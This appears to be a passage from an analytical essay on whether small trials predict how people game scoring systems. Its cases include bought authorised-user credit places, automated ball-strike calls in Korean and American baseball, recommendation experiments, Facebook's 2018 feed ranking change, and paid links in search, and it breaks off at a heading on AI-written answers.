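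### Buying a place on a stranger's credit card

In the United States, gaming by credit applicants grew into a business. A cardholder can add another person to an account as an "authorised user", as many families do so that a spouse or adult child can use the card. The account's history, often including years of on-time payments, can then appear on that person's credit file and raise their score, even though they are not responsible for the debt.

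By the mid-2000s, companies were selling these places to strangers online. A customer with a poor score paid hundreds or thousands of dollars, part of which went to a cardholder with a good record, and the customer usually never saw the card. The customer then looked like a safer borrower without handling money any differently, so this was gaming by almost any definition.

A customer either buys a place or doesn't, and whether it is worth buying depends heavily on how much money is at stake. Suppose a place costs $1,000 and raises someone's score enough to cut the interest rate on a $200,000, 30-year mortgage from 7% to 6%. That saves about $1,580 a year, while the same cut on a $1,000 card balance saves $10 a year. A lender that tested the score on small card balances would have met few customers who had bought a place to get a lower rate, but a mortgage lender using the same score could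 have met many.

But stakes alone don't explain when the trade grew quickly, because Americans had been taking out mortgages and adding relatives to their cards for decades before. Then companies that could earn a fee on every match made it easy for strangers to find each other. A widely used score also gave these companies a large market, because the same purchase could help with a mortgage, a car loan and a new card. The case therefore fits the view that gaming spreads through advisers and scale at least as well as it fits the view that stakes determine how far it spreads.

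Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have ended the benefit of buying a place on someone's account, but it would also have penalised people with a genuine connection to the account, especially spouses with little credit history of their own. US rules against lending discrimination require lenders that use credit history to consider accounts that married couples share. In 2008 the company decided that the new version would count authorised users, but would use an undisclosed method to reduce the benefit of places that people appeared to have bought.

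The trade continued after the new safeguard was introduced. Mortgage lenders kept using older versions of the score for many years, so the safeguard didn't protect the loans on which customers had most to gain. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that was still selling such places. The complaint was about what the company had promised customers and the fees it charged them in advance. It is unclear how much money lenders have lost to the practice, and some customers may have paid for an improvement they never got.

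A robust rule like the Kenyan one would have had difficulty here. It can reduce the weight on a behaviour that everybody finds easy to change, but the same entry on a credit file may come from a spouse or be bought through a website, so reducing its weight harms honest spouses as well as buyers. Fair Isaac needed a way to tell the two apart, not just an estimate of how hard the entry is to manipulate on average.

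### An experiment that could settle the matter

To separate the effect of the reward from the effect of knowing the rule, a lender would have to vary both at random with real loans. It could invite people to apply for a loan without stating the amount. Just before they answered the questions, it would tell each applicant the amount, chosen at random from $5, $20, $50 and $200. A random half of the applicants offered each amount would also see how the score worked. Since everyone would already have decided to apply, the groups would differ only by chance.

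Repayment would then be difficult to compare, because a $200 loan is harder to repay than a $5 one. The lender could avoid this by raising every approved loan to $200 after people had answered, without telling them beforehand. All borrowers would owe the same amount and differ only in what they had expected to gain when they answered. The lender would also need to approve people regardless of their scores, since it can't learn whether a low score was right if it rejects the applicant.

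Four amounts and two levels of disclosure would make eight groups. If a fifth of borrowers default, about 2,000 loans in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 15 points in the Gini coefficient. By comparison, the Kenyan questionnaire had about 68 people in each test sample. The eight groups would need 16,000 loans in total, and the lender would lose $640,000 if nobody who defaulted repaid anything. That is a lot for a researcher to raise, but not for a large lender deciding whether to use a score across a whole country.

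Lenders could extrapolate from small pilots if the score's accuracy fell steadily as the promised amount rose, but not if it dropped suddenly between $50 and $200. If accuracy fell only among people who had seen the rule, knowing the rule would matter more than the money, at least for loans of this size. If it also fell among people who hadn't seen the rule, but for them only at $200, that would be good evidence that a large enough reward makes people search for the rule themselves.

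A single application would still give people little time to search, and scattered applicants would have few chances to share what they learn. The lender could repeat the offer every month for a year and assign whole towns, rather than individuals, to each version. Assigning towns would require many more borrowers, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. The lender could also see whether the groups that started without the rule caught up with those that had it.

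## Sport: did trials in lesser leagues predict play at the top?

Top-level baseball in South Korea and the United States now uses an automated system to judge pitches, and both countries tried it in lesser leagues first. Players at the top have more money and attention at stake, so if people adapt mainly when stakes are high, players should have adapted much less in the trials than they do at the top. Cameras record every pitch, so this is easier to check in baseball than in lending.

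### Balls, strikes and framing

A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher crouching behind him. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box roughly from the batter's knees to the middle of his torso. A pitch that touches the zone is a strike, and any other pitch is a ball. After three strikes the batter is out, and after four balls he walks to first base unopposed.

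A pitch arrives in about half a second, so umpires make mistakes near the edges of the strike zone. Catchers try to exploit this by "framing" pitches, which means catching a ball just outside the zone and moving the glove slightly so that it looks like a strike. This is gaming under the broad definition, because it changes the umpire's call without changing the path of the ball. But Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Baseball* that players and fans value framing as an art, and that many feared losing it to automation.

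The automated ball-strike system, or ABS, tracks the ball with cameras and compares its path with a zone scaled to the batter's height. In Korea the system judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, the umpire hears the result through an earpiece, and nobody can appeal. In the United States the umpire still makes the call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it by tapping his head, and the system's ruling is then final. A team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice. Managers and coaches may not take part, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page on the American league's statistics site.

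### Two rollouts

The Korean league began testing the system in its feeder league in 2020 and introduced it in every top-league game at the start of 2024. The American league first tested it in a partner league in 2019, then in its own minor leagues. In 2025 the American league let players challenge calls throughout Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, and tried this in major-league spring training, the practice games before the season. Since 2026 players have been able to challenge calls in every major-league game.

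For most of those seven years the Americans were changing the system as they tested it. The first version used the three-dimensional box in the rulebook. A curveball, which drops sharply as it arrives, could clip the front of that box and count as a strike, although umpires had always called such pitches balls. Players complained, and the league eventually replaced the box with a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. According to Wang and colleagues, the league also moved the top of the zone between 51% and 56% of the batter's height before choosing 53.5% in 2024. It tested full automation too, but in a league survey that year 8% of players and coaches wanted it, while 54% preferred challenges.

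These early trials revealed a real weakness at modest stakes. A pitcher who practised curveballs that clipped the front of the box could have earned strikes that no batter thought fair. But a trial can only help predict how people will respond to the system being tested, and the Americans settled on the present one in 2024. Only the last two Triple-A seasons before the launch are therefore much use for predicting what happened in 2026.

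### How Korean players responded

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analysed 1,203,755 pitches from Korea's top league, thrown over three seasons with human umpires (2021 to 2023) and three with the automated system.

Framing stopped working immediately under the automated system. Under human umpires, some catchers reliably got more strikes than their teammates on similar pitches. Cho and Lee rated each catcher twice, using alternate games from the same season, and the two ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.81. Under the automated system, the ratings were no more consistent than random noise. The gap between an average catcher and one who was one standard deviation better fell from about 4.5 runs a season to less than one. Automation removed this established form of gaming because the cameras track the ball, not the catcher's glove.

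Pitchers could now get more called strikes at the top of the strike zone. The system called practically all pitches in the upper third of the zone strikes, whereas human umpires had called about a seventh of them balls. The share of pitches in that third or above it rose from 30.2% in 2023 to 34.6% in 2024.

Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, since the share had already risen by two points between 2021 and 2023. To separate the system's effect from this earlier trend, Cho and Lee calculated how much each type of pitch gained or lost in each part of the zone when the system took over. They then checked whether pitchers moved towards the winning locations faster in 2024 than in 2023. The acceleration across all pitchers was small and could be due to chance, but it was large and clear among left-handers, who had not joined the earlier trend and caught up with the others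 within a season.

Right-handers were probably not preparing for the new system in 2023, because human umpires were still making the calls and a pitcher would have gained nothing by aiming for the automated zone early. Cho and Lee treat the right-handers' earlier move as part of a longer trend in the game, so the left-handers are the best evidence of a response to automation.

That response also faded. Left-handed pitchers' share of high pitches was 2.8 percentage points greater in 2024 than in 2023, but by 2026 the difference was only 1.1 points and no longer statistically reliable. They may have thrown too many high pitches at first and then cut back, or batters may have learned to punish them. Either way, a one-season pilot would have overstated the lasting change, an error that novelty can also cause.

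Batters did not detectably change which pitches they swung at. The new system should have mattered most to tall batters. Human umpires had set the top of the strike zone at almost the same height for everybody, about 102 cm above the ground for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest, and the automated system raised it to 110 cm for the tallest. Yet tall batters swung no more often than before at the high pitches that had become strikes. The margin of error is more than five percentage points either way for a ten-centimetre difference in height, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

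A second, more precise test looks at close pitches to batters with two strikes. Human umpires were reluctant to call a third strike on these pitches, but the automated system isn't. A batter who let one go by therefore became about seven percentage points more likely to be out, which gave him a good reason to swing. Relative to other situations, batters with two strikes swung at close pitches only 0.8 percentage points more often, and even that increase could be chance.

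Lee, Han and Ko (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, had found the same contrast after half a season. Pitchers were throwing more high fastballs, while batters swung at pitches in each part of the zone about as often as before. Lee, Han and Ko suggested that batters would benefit from specialised training and might refine their approach over several seasons. Individual batters may well have done so, but Cho and Lee's league-wide figures still showed no clear sign of it two years later.

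### Why pitchers changed and batters didn't

Cho and Lee attribute the contrast to the difficulty of changing a habit, an explanation similar to the fixed-cost model of gaming described earlier. A pitcher can change his plan between games because he decides where to aim before he throws, whereas a batter decides whether to swing in a fraction of a second and would have to retrain a reflex.

The reward for retraining is also small. If nobody changes their behaviour, the system adds at most one strike in every 23 turns at bat, when a left-handed pitcher faces a left-handed batter. The average over all pairings is about one in every 51. A regular batter has around 550 turns in a season, so he receives about 11 extra strikes. Cho and Lee estimate that turning a ball into a strike takes 0.135 runs from the batting team, so those strikes take away about a run and a half a year.

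Cho and Lee also argue that pitchers have more to gain, because one plan works against every batter. This is less convincing, since the runs that batters lose are runs that pitchers save, and a regular starting pitcher faces roughly as many batters in a season as a regular batter has turns. The difference in how hard it is to adjust probably matters more, but they infer that difficulty from the players' behaviour rather than measure it.

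The Korean batters show that people don't always adapt when a decision matters to them. Their careers were at stake in the country's top league, and the rule was published, but they didn't detectably change over three seasons. Adaptation depends on how much a person can gain by adjusting to the particular system, which may be very little even when the contest matters enormously. A lender could likewise see little adaptation in a behaviour that changes its score only slightly, however large the loan.

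Neither study compares pitches from the feeder league's trials with those in the top league, so there is no direct evidence from Korea on whether the trials gave any warning. But the top league's pitchers had changed their aim by the middle of the first season, so four years of trials should have been long enough to reveal the same change, provided the feeder league's pitchers had a similar reason to make it.

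The Korean data also show that a short baseline can mislead. An earlier study, by Song, Kang and Paulsen, attributed a decline in star batters' results to umpires no longer favouring them. Cho and Lee found that umpires probably did favour stars, but that the advantage was worth only about one run a season. When they compared the automated seasons with 2023 alone, as earlier work had done, the stars' decline was about four times as large as when they also included 2022. The stars had evidently done unusually well in 2023. An organisation could make the same mistake by comparing a pilot only with the previous year.

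### American challenges from Triple-A to the playoffs

The American rollout allows a direct comparison between a trial and full use. The Triple-A figures cover the 2025 season and come from *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on the major leagues' website. The major-league figures come from two reports by Blum (2026), *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* and *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*. A challenge succeeds when the system overturns the umpire's call. "Fielding team" means the catcher or, rarely, the pitcher.

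| | Triple-A 2025 | Spring training 2026 | Major-league season 2026 | First 25 playoff games 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges per game | about 4.2 | about 4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Success rate, all challenges | 50% | 53% | 54% | 59% |
| Success rate, batters | 45% | 45% | 49% | 57% |
| Success rate, fielding team | 55% | 60% | about 58% | 60% |

Players made almost the same number of challenges per game in Triple-A and the major leagues. The Triple-A article used for the first row counts pitches, not games. It gives 9,432 challenges on just over 861,000 pitches, or 1.1%, compared with 1.4% in spring training and about 1.5% in the major-league season. These rates would suggest that the trial underestimated how often players would challenge, but the Triple-A pitch count is probably too high. Triple-A's 30 teams each play about 150 games, which makes 2,250 games in all, so 861,000 pitches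 would mean more than 380 per game, when about 300 is normal. At least one challenge occurred in 98.5% of Triple-A games and in 98.7% of major-league games up to late August.

The trial's main error was underestimating the success rate. Major-league players won about four percentage points more of their challenges than Triple-A players, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance with around 10,000 challenges in each season. The gap was similar for batters and fielding teams, so the trial correctly predicted that catchers would do better than batters, and by roughly how much. A league that planned around the Triple-A figures would have had few surprises.

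The trial may even have shown which clubs would be good at challenging. Blum reports that successful challenges gained the Cincinnati Reds a net 16.8 runs in 2026, the most of any team, while Cleveland came last with a net loss of 13.4. By a common rule of thumb, ten runs are worth one win, so the gap is worth about three wins in a 162-game season. In the 2025 trial, Cincinnati's Triple-A club had the best success rate of any fielding team, at 68%. The Athletics' Triple-A club had the best success rate for batters, at 54%, and the Athletics ranked third in the major leagues at challenging a year later. These two clubs are weak evidence because they were picked out afterwards, and a proper test would compare all 30.

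Players' success rate hardly changed during the season, although it should have risen if they needed time to learn. They won 54% of the first 175 challenges, according to TSN's *MLB reveals 54 per cent overturn rate after opening weekend* (2026). By mid-June the rate was 53.3% of 4,452, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), and it finished at 54%. Catchers' success rate fell from 64% on the opening weekend to 59.4% by mid-June.

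Players won 59% of their challenges in the playoffs, where the stakes were highest. But that is only 71 of 121 challenges, so the five-point difference from the regular season could easily be chance. The playoffs also involve better teams. Blum points out that a team keeps a challenge when it wins, so a higher success rate also gives it more chances to challenge.

### Where spring training misled

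Spring training is the trial with the least at stake. The results don't count, clubs use the games to prepare players and try things out, and regular players leave early. Even so, the overall success rate, the gap between batters and catchers, and the share of pitches challenged were all close to those in the following season.

One kind of behaviour seen in Triple-A did not appear in spring training: saving challenges for the end of the game. Triple-A teams challenged 2.1% of eligible pitches in the first inning (a game has nine) and nearly 5% in the ninth, when an unused challenge was about to become worthless. Spring training teams showed no such increase. The stakes explanation predicts this, since teams have little reason to save a challenge for the end of a game they don't need to win, but it also mattered that the best players had usually left by then.

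On the other hand, batters with two strikes against them challenged almost as often in spring training (17% of eligible pitches) as in Triple-A (20%), although they challenged only about 5% overall in both. A strikeout is embarrassing even in a practice game, so a low-stakes trial may still reveal behaviour that depends on an immediate personal reward, while missing behaviour that depends on the final result.

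### The umpires adapted too

Challenges are also a check on umpires, who see their mistakes replayed on the stadium screen. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how umpires responded, using 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges from the first five months of the 2026 season. They estimated where umpires drew the line between balls and strikes each year, and how consistently umpires applied it.

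In 2026 umpires called a smaller strike zone than the trend of the previous 11 years predicted. For the most common type of fastball, they had previously called strikes on an average of 41.9% of pitches just outside the automated zone, and in 2026 they did so on 25.0%. They moved the edge of their zone closer to the system's, but their consistency in judging which side of it a pitch was on improved no faster than before.

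The umpires may have wanted to avoid public corrections. But the league also introduced a new definition of the zone in 2026, and Lee and colleagues can't separate the two causes. Their analysis of individual games somewhat supports the first explanation. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called strikes more readily at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. The change had disappeared by the start of their next game, which suggests a brief reaction to criticism rather than lasting learning.

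The Triple-A challenge figures did not directly show this, because major-league games mostly have different umpires. The umpires' response also makes the steady success rate harder to interpret. Players may have become better at spotting mistakes during the season while umpires made fewer obvious ones, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

Players still have plenty of room to improve. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and a team had a challenge available, batters challenged only about 19–30% of the time and fielding teams 31–65%. Lee and colleagues found that players' decisions followed what they could see during play more closely than the exact location of the pitch. A single season can't show whether clubs will train players to catch more of these mistakes. If they do, the 2025 trial will look like a less accurate predictor in a few years than it does now.

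### Good tactics and gaming

Most of this behaviour is strategic adaptation but not gaming. A challenge succeeds only if the umpire was wrong, so a team that improves at challenging corrects more bad calls. Saving challenges for important moments is also part of the contest the league wanted. Batters in Triple-A won 36% of their challenges when they had two strikes, compared with 51% at other times. They sensibly accepted worse odds because a third strike would end their turn.

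Leaving challenges to the catcher is another reasonable tactic. A team can't challenge again after two failures. If a game offered unlimited opportunities, a player who is right with probability *p* would win an average of 2*p*/(1 − *p*) challenges before the team ran out. That is 1.9 at the batters' success rate of 49% and 2.9 at the catchers' 59%. Some clubs seem to have reached this conclusion by the end of the season. When the Milwaukee Brewers and Tampa Bay Rays reached the championship, the major leagues' website published *In the first World Series with ABS, will any hitters challenge?* (2026). If hitters began to hold back only late in the season, the reason to do so was already available from the Triple-A trial.

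In Korea, the automated system rules on every pitch that a batter lets pass, so people in the dugout can see how it treats each part of the strike zone. Lee and colleagues describe teams passing pitch locations to players with hand signals or a board divided into nine numbered squares. These signals help players learn the rule but don't affect the system's rulings. In the United States, the system rules only on challenged pitches, so a team learns much less from each game.

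Gaming the automated verdict would be difficult. A pitcher can't make a ball appear to cross the zone when it doesn't. A batter would benefit from seeming shorter, because that would lower the top of his zone, but Major League Baseball measures players standing up straight without their cleats. The main form of gaming left in the United States is framing, where the catcher tries to make a pitch look like a strike to the umpire. The challenge format was designed to preserve it. In Triple-A, players challenged fewer than 7% of the pitches near the edges that batters let pass, so framing was still worthwhile on the rest.

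This limits what a lender can learn from baseball. An automated umpire directly measures what the league cares about, the path of the ball, so a pitcher who wants more strikes has to throw more strikes. A credit score based on phone top-ups relies on something that is only a sign of whether somebody will repay a loan. Whatever the stakes, trials of a system that directly measures what matters should be better forecasts than trials of a credit score.

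### What else differs between the leagues

Triple-A and the major leagues differ in more than stakes. Major-league players and umpires are more skilled, and clubs have more analysts working on the major-league team. These differences could hide an effect of stakes. For instance, better players should win more challenges, but better umpires leave them fewer mistakes to find. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* also warns of this and advises readers not to expect an exact repeat of the Triple-A results.

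The stakes in Triple-A and the major leagues also differ less than the salaries do. A Triple-A player competes for promotion to the major leagues, which could multiply his pay, so a third strike matters to him as well. The trial was therefore very different from offering a borrower $5 to test a $200 loan. It used real competition, a published rule and a full season, so players had both a reason to adapt and time to do it.

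On balance, the American evidence supports the view that pilots are often right. If stakes or scale had a large effect on how players use challenges, some other difference between the leagues would have to cancel it almost exactly, for both batters and catchers. But we can learn little from this evidence about how much gaming a low-stakes pilot would miss, because the challenge system offers so little to game. The Korean results support one part of the stakes explanation, that people adapt when they gain more than they lose by doing so. But they also suggest that a trial can reveal such adaptation quickly if the rule is public and changing behaviour is easy.

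Players who move between the leagues offer a better test. Clubs promote Triple-A players throughout the season, and Triple-A umpires fill in at major-league games. Researchers could compare how often a catcher challenges, and how often he is right, in the weeks before and after his promotion, using only games with umpires who work at both levels. His skill and the quality of the umpiring would be roughly constant, so a sudden change in his behaviour would suggest that the higher stakes or advice from his new club's analysts had affected him.

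## Search ranking and recommendation: can a small test show how publishers will respond?

Search engines and video sites usually test a new ranking on a small random share of their users, and Google says it usually starts with 0.1%. Such an A/B test reliably measures users' immediate reactions, but it doesn't split the people who make the pages and videos into groups. Each publisher gets visitors from both versions of the ranking and can't tell which version sent them.

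Suppose a page gets 1,000 visits a day from a search engine, and a new ranking would double that. If 1% of users see the new ranking, they supply 20 visits a day instead of 10, so the page's total rises by 1%, to 1,010. If the page's daily traffic has a standard deviation of 100 visits, the publisher would need more than four years of data from before the pilot, and the same amount from during it, to detect the increase reliably. The table shows how quickly the time needed falls as the share of users in the pilot rises, assuming that each day's variation is independent of the last.

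| Share of users who see the new ranking | Visits a day | Days of data needed before the test, and again during it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | about 1,570 |
| 5% | 1,050 | about 63 |
| 10% | 1,100 | about 16 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 |

A publisher that reads about the test in the news doesn't need to detect it, but a small test may not bring in enough to cover the cost of a rewrite, as in the earlier $1,000 example. Even a free rewrite can reduce traffic. Suppose it would gain a page 500 visits a day if everyone saw the new ranking, but lose it 20 a day if everyone saw the old one. The page then loses visits overall until the new ranking reaches about 4% of users, so in a 1% test the publisher does better to leave the page as it is.

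### Two kinds of launch at Roblox

Zheng and Zhao, who proposed the formula for algorithm adaptation bias, work at Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users. They describe two kinds of change that performed better after launch than in tests. One was a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that represent items in the recommendation feed. Roblox launched it in two phases, each for a different group of users. A/B tests before each phase found no clear effect on the company's main measures, but those measures improved after each launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators updated their pictures to suit the new format once it was live. The other kind of change altered what the ranking system was optimized for, and produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch.

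If creators did respond this way, their changes were useful rather than an attempt to game the system, because a picture that suits its frame helps players see what they are choosing. In that case, the tests were too pessimistic about a change that creators later improved.

The evidence is thin, though. Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of any effect or explain how they measured results after launch, when there may have been nobody left on the old version to compare with. They also don't report how many other launches matched their tests. The gains could also have grown without any effort by creators, because items that the new format favoured got more clicks, and the system then recommended them more.

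Creators' adaptation alone does not easily explain the second phase of the thumbnail launch. Creators already had a reason to update their pictures by then, so the second test should have picked up some of the benefit, but it also found no clear effect. Perhaps few creators had done so, or the second group of users preferred different games. But feedback within the recommendation system fits the result at least as well, since it could have started again with each new group.

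### Viewers can adapt even in a small test

Unlike a publisher, a viewer in an A/B test deals with only one version of the system, so her clicks shape her own recommendations as much as they would after a full launch. A small test can therefore show how viewers adapt, if they know or can guess which signals the system uses.

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether listeners change their behaviour to influence their recommendations. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told half of them that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half only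 that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the rest neither.

Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so the groups differed only in what they believed. People who thought the system tracked likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked their listening time. Promising people personal recommendations increased the number of songs they rated by 3.6, and also led them to skip more songs within the first five seconds. The promise's effect on ratings was about three times as large among people who used music services more than once a week as among the rest. Frequent listeners presumably care more about good recommendations,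 so this supports the view that people adapt more when they have more to gain.

If people rated more songs to get better recommendations, the information about ratings should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Some participants may have taken the information as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions didn't mention. For example, the promise of recommendations increased clicks on the player's pause and back buttons, and people who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings. The extra clicks are good evidence that the promise itself changed behaviour. The difference in ratings is weaker evidence, because someone concentrating on how long to listen may forget to rate the song.

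It is hard to generalise from ten minutes of listening to music. The researchers also told people what the system tracked, whereas users of real platforms mostly have to work it out. In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described trying to steer the recommendations they get elsewhere, for instance by using private browsing or not pressing "like" on a song they enjoyed. ChatGPT produced that figure by classifying their written answers, and its results varied a lot between runs. Still, the experiment shows that some adaptation doesn't require many people or much money. A platform that tests a new system on 1% of viewers may miss this behaviour because those viewers don't yet know how the system works, rather than because the test group is small.

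### Facebook's 2018 change to its feed

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less than before. The company decided to rank posts in its News Feed by how many "meaningful social interactions" they would produce, especially between friends and family. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article by Metz, uses leaked internal documents to reconstruct how Facebook chose the new formula. Facebook built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used earlier experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. A spokeswoman said that Facebook then tried three strengths of the formula on a subset of users.

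The formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a "significant" comment 30. A comment could count as significant if it contained about five or more different words, whether kind or furious. Significant comments between strangers earned only 0.3 times as much, but an angry one was still worth nine points.

Facebook had therefore studied its users fairly carefully, including how often they would post. But Metz describes no research on how publishers or political parties would respond, and a trial on a subset of users could hardly have shown this.

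Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 and introduced it over the next few months. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article that also draws on internal documents, compares publishers' traffic in the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. Traffic to BuzzFeed, an online publisher that depended heavily on Facebook, fell by 13%, and traffic to the right-wing site Breitbart fell by 46%. Publishers could notice losses this large without four years of data.

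That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, a list mocking white people, had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticising it or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care were having trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

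In tests in August 2018, the company found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said that their feeds had got worse. If publishers and parties were provoking arguments to collect comments, they were gaming the ranking in the broad sense, because they raised their posts' scores without producing the friendly exchanges that Facebook said it wanted.

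### How good the Facebook evidence is

The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and Facebook's researchers did not name the party. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning, and BuzzFeed had lost traffic because of the change it was criticising. Other events could also have made politics angrier. Clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, for example, may explain much of the 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the following 15 months.

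Outsiders can check some of the documents through *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index that Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published on the news site Gizmodo. It lists the report on political parties and a survey of a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", so Facebook seems to have kept some users off that year's ranking changes. Such a holdout can measure how users react to a ranking, but it would have missed most of the parties' response, because a party that turns negative does so for all its followers, including those in the holdout.

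Studies by outside researchers confirm that publishers' rewards changed, but provide less clear evidence on whether publishers changed what they wrote. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) analysed how Facebook users shared news articles between 2017 and 2019. After the change, engagement shifted from reliable mainstream outlets to unreliable ones, and the articles people shared became more divisive. The second finding is less certain because it relies on a language model's estimates of divisiveness. These shifts gave publishers an incentive to become more divisive. They also suggest another explanation for what Facebook's staff noticed. The ranking could have made the feed angrier by promoting angry posts that already existed, even if nobody wrote angrier ones.

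Local political parties in the United States are a similarly uncertain case. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that shares of Republican parties' posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. The shift began towards the end of 2018, almost a year after Facebook's announcement. Parties may have needed that long to learn what worked, or something else may have caused the shift. One of the researchers said in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that they couldn't determine the cause without seeing the algorithm.

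Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, come closest to measuring what publishers did. They analysed posts from 2012 to 2023 by a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and used earlier trends to forecast what would have happened without the change. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast, but the number of political posts was within 1% of the forecast. If both estimates are right, total posts must have been about 13% lower than expected, and nearly all the missing posts were about something other than politics.

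Zaman and colleagues counted what pages published, not what users saw, so their data are weak evidence for their conclusion that Facebook's ranking had filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. A better explanation for a fall in published posts is that hobby and entertainment pages posted less, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their work. Those pages would have been withdrawing rather than gaming the ranking. The study doesn't measure whether political posts became more negative, so the evidence for that still comes mainly from what publishers and parties told Facebook.

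### A slower rollout in 2021 and 2022

Facebook later reversed part of this policy in a staged rollout. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company announcement with later updates, describes how Facebook began testing ways to show less political content in February 2021. By October the tests had reached more than 80 countries, but a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Facebook is testing its 'less political' News Feed in 75 new countries* said that only "a small percentage of people" in each country saw the new version. A newspaper with readers in one country would therefore have seen little difference in its traffic, despite the number of countries in the trial. On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had introduced the changes for everybody, putting less weight on comments and shares when ranking political posts.

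*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) examines how major American newspapers responded by comparing the print and online headlines of the same articles. Headlines counted as slanted if they used phrases that one party's members of Congress favoured. Before the full launch, the gap in slant between the two versions was 0.71 points wider for each extra point of slant in the print headline. In the three weeks after the launch, this figure fell to 0.41. The number of people who saw each post fell by about 27%, but those who saw it were about as likely as before to comment or share, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is an unlikely explanation.

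Newspapers changed their headlines within weeks of a full launch that followed 17 months of tests. The new headlines weren't necessarily more neutral. Articles with slanted print headlines had more slanted online headlines than before, because editors made fewer changes to the print headline when they put it online.

The study covers only 11 newspapers, and Facebook announced the launch on the day Shen uses as its start. Editors may have reacted to the announcement rather than to the lost views. Shen also doesn't measure whether editors had begun to adapt during the tests, so we don't know how large a response the tests missed. But if editors had already adapted fully, the launch should have made no difference.

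The amount of political news hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues estimate that political posts fell by only about 0.5% after February 2021. A small change would be expected in the first year, when the test covered a small share of users. But the estimate stayed about the same when they included months after the full launch, and Shen found no change in the number of posts that outlets published each day. Like the Indonesian families with their televisions, publishers changed what was easy to change. An editor can reword a headline in a minute, while giving up political coverage would mean changing what the newspaper does.

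### Buying links to rise in search results

Publishers' responses to search ranking developed over years. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and two colleagues described PageRank, a method that ranks a page higher if many pages, or important ones, link to it. They considered that people might buy links, but thought the cost kept the problem under control. Google was then a research project at Stanford University, and a high position in its results was worth almost nothing to a shop. Within a few years a high position could be worth millions, and companies were buying and selling links.

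The case of the American retailer J.C. Penney shows how much bought links could raise a site's search ranking. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the company had ranked first for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, including the Christmas season. It had been helped by thousands of links from unrelated websites, many of them evidently paid for. Google demoted the company's pages. J.C. Penney said that it hadn't authorised the links, and dismissed its search consultants. Over nine days, the company's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 to 52. The fall probably overstates how much the links had helped, since Google was punishing the site as well as cancelling their benefit.

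Google had long prohibited paid links meant to raise rankings, but it needed to detect them on a large scale. In April 2012 it introduced an update, later known as Penguin, that demoted sites for manipulative links and other tricks. Google estimated that the update noticeably affected about 3% of searches in English. An A/B test in 1998 could not have revealed the later trade in paid links. Hardly anybody was buying links yet, so searchers would have rightly preferred the new link-based results.

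Publishers today are much better prepared to respond. Shen reports that search specialists became common at major newspapers in the mid-to-late 2010s, with duties that typically include improving headlines for searchers and monitoring rankings. Much of this work is useful to readers, since a clear headline helps them find the article they want. But a newsroom that already pays somebody to watch its rankings will find out about a new ranking sooner, and at little extra cost.

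### Influencing AI-written answers

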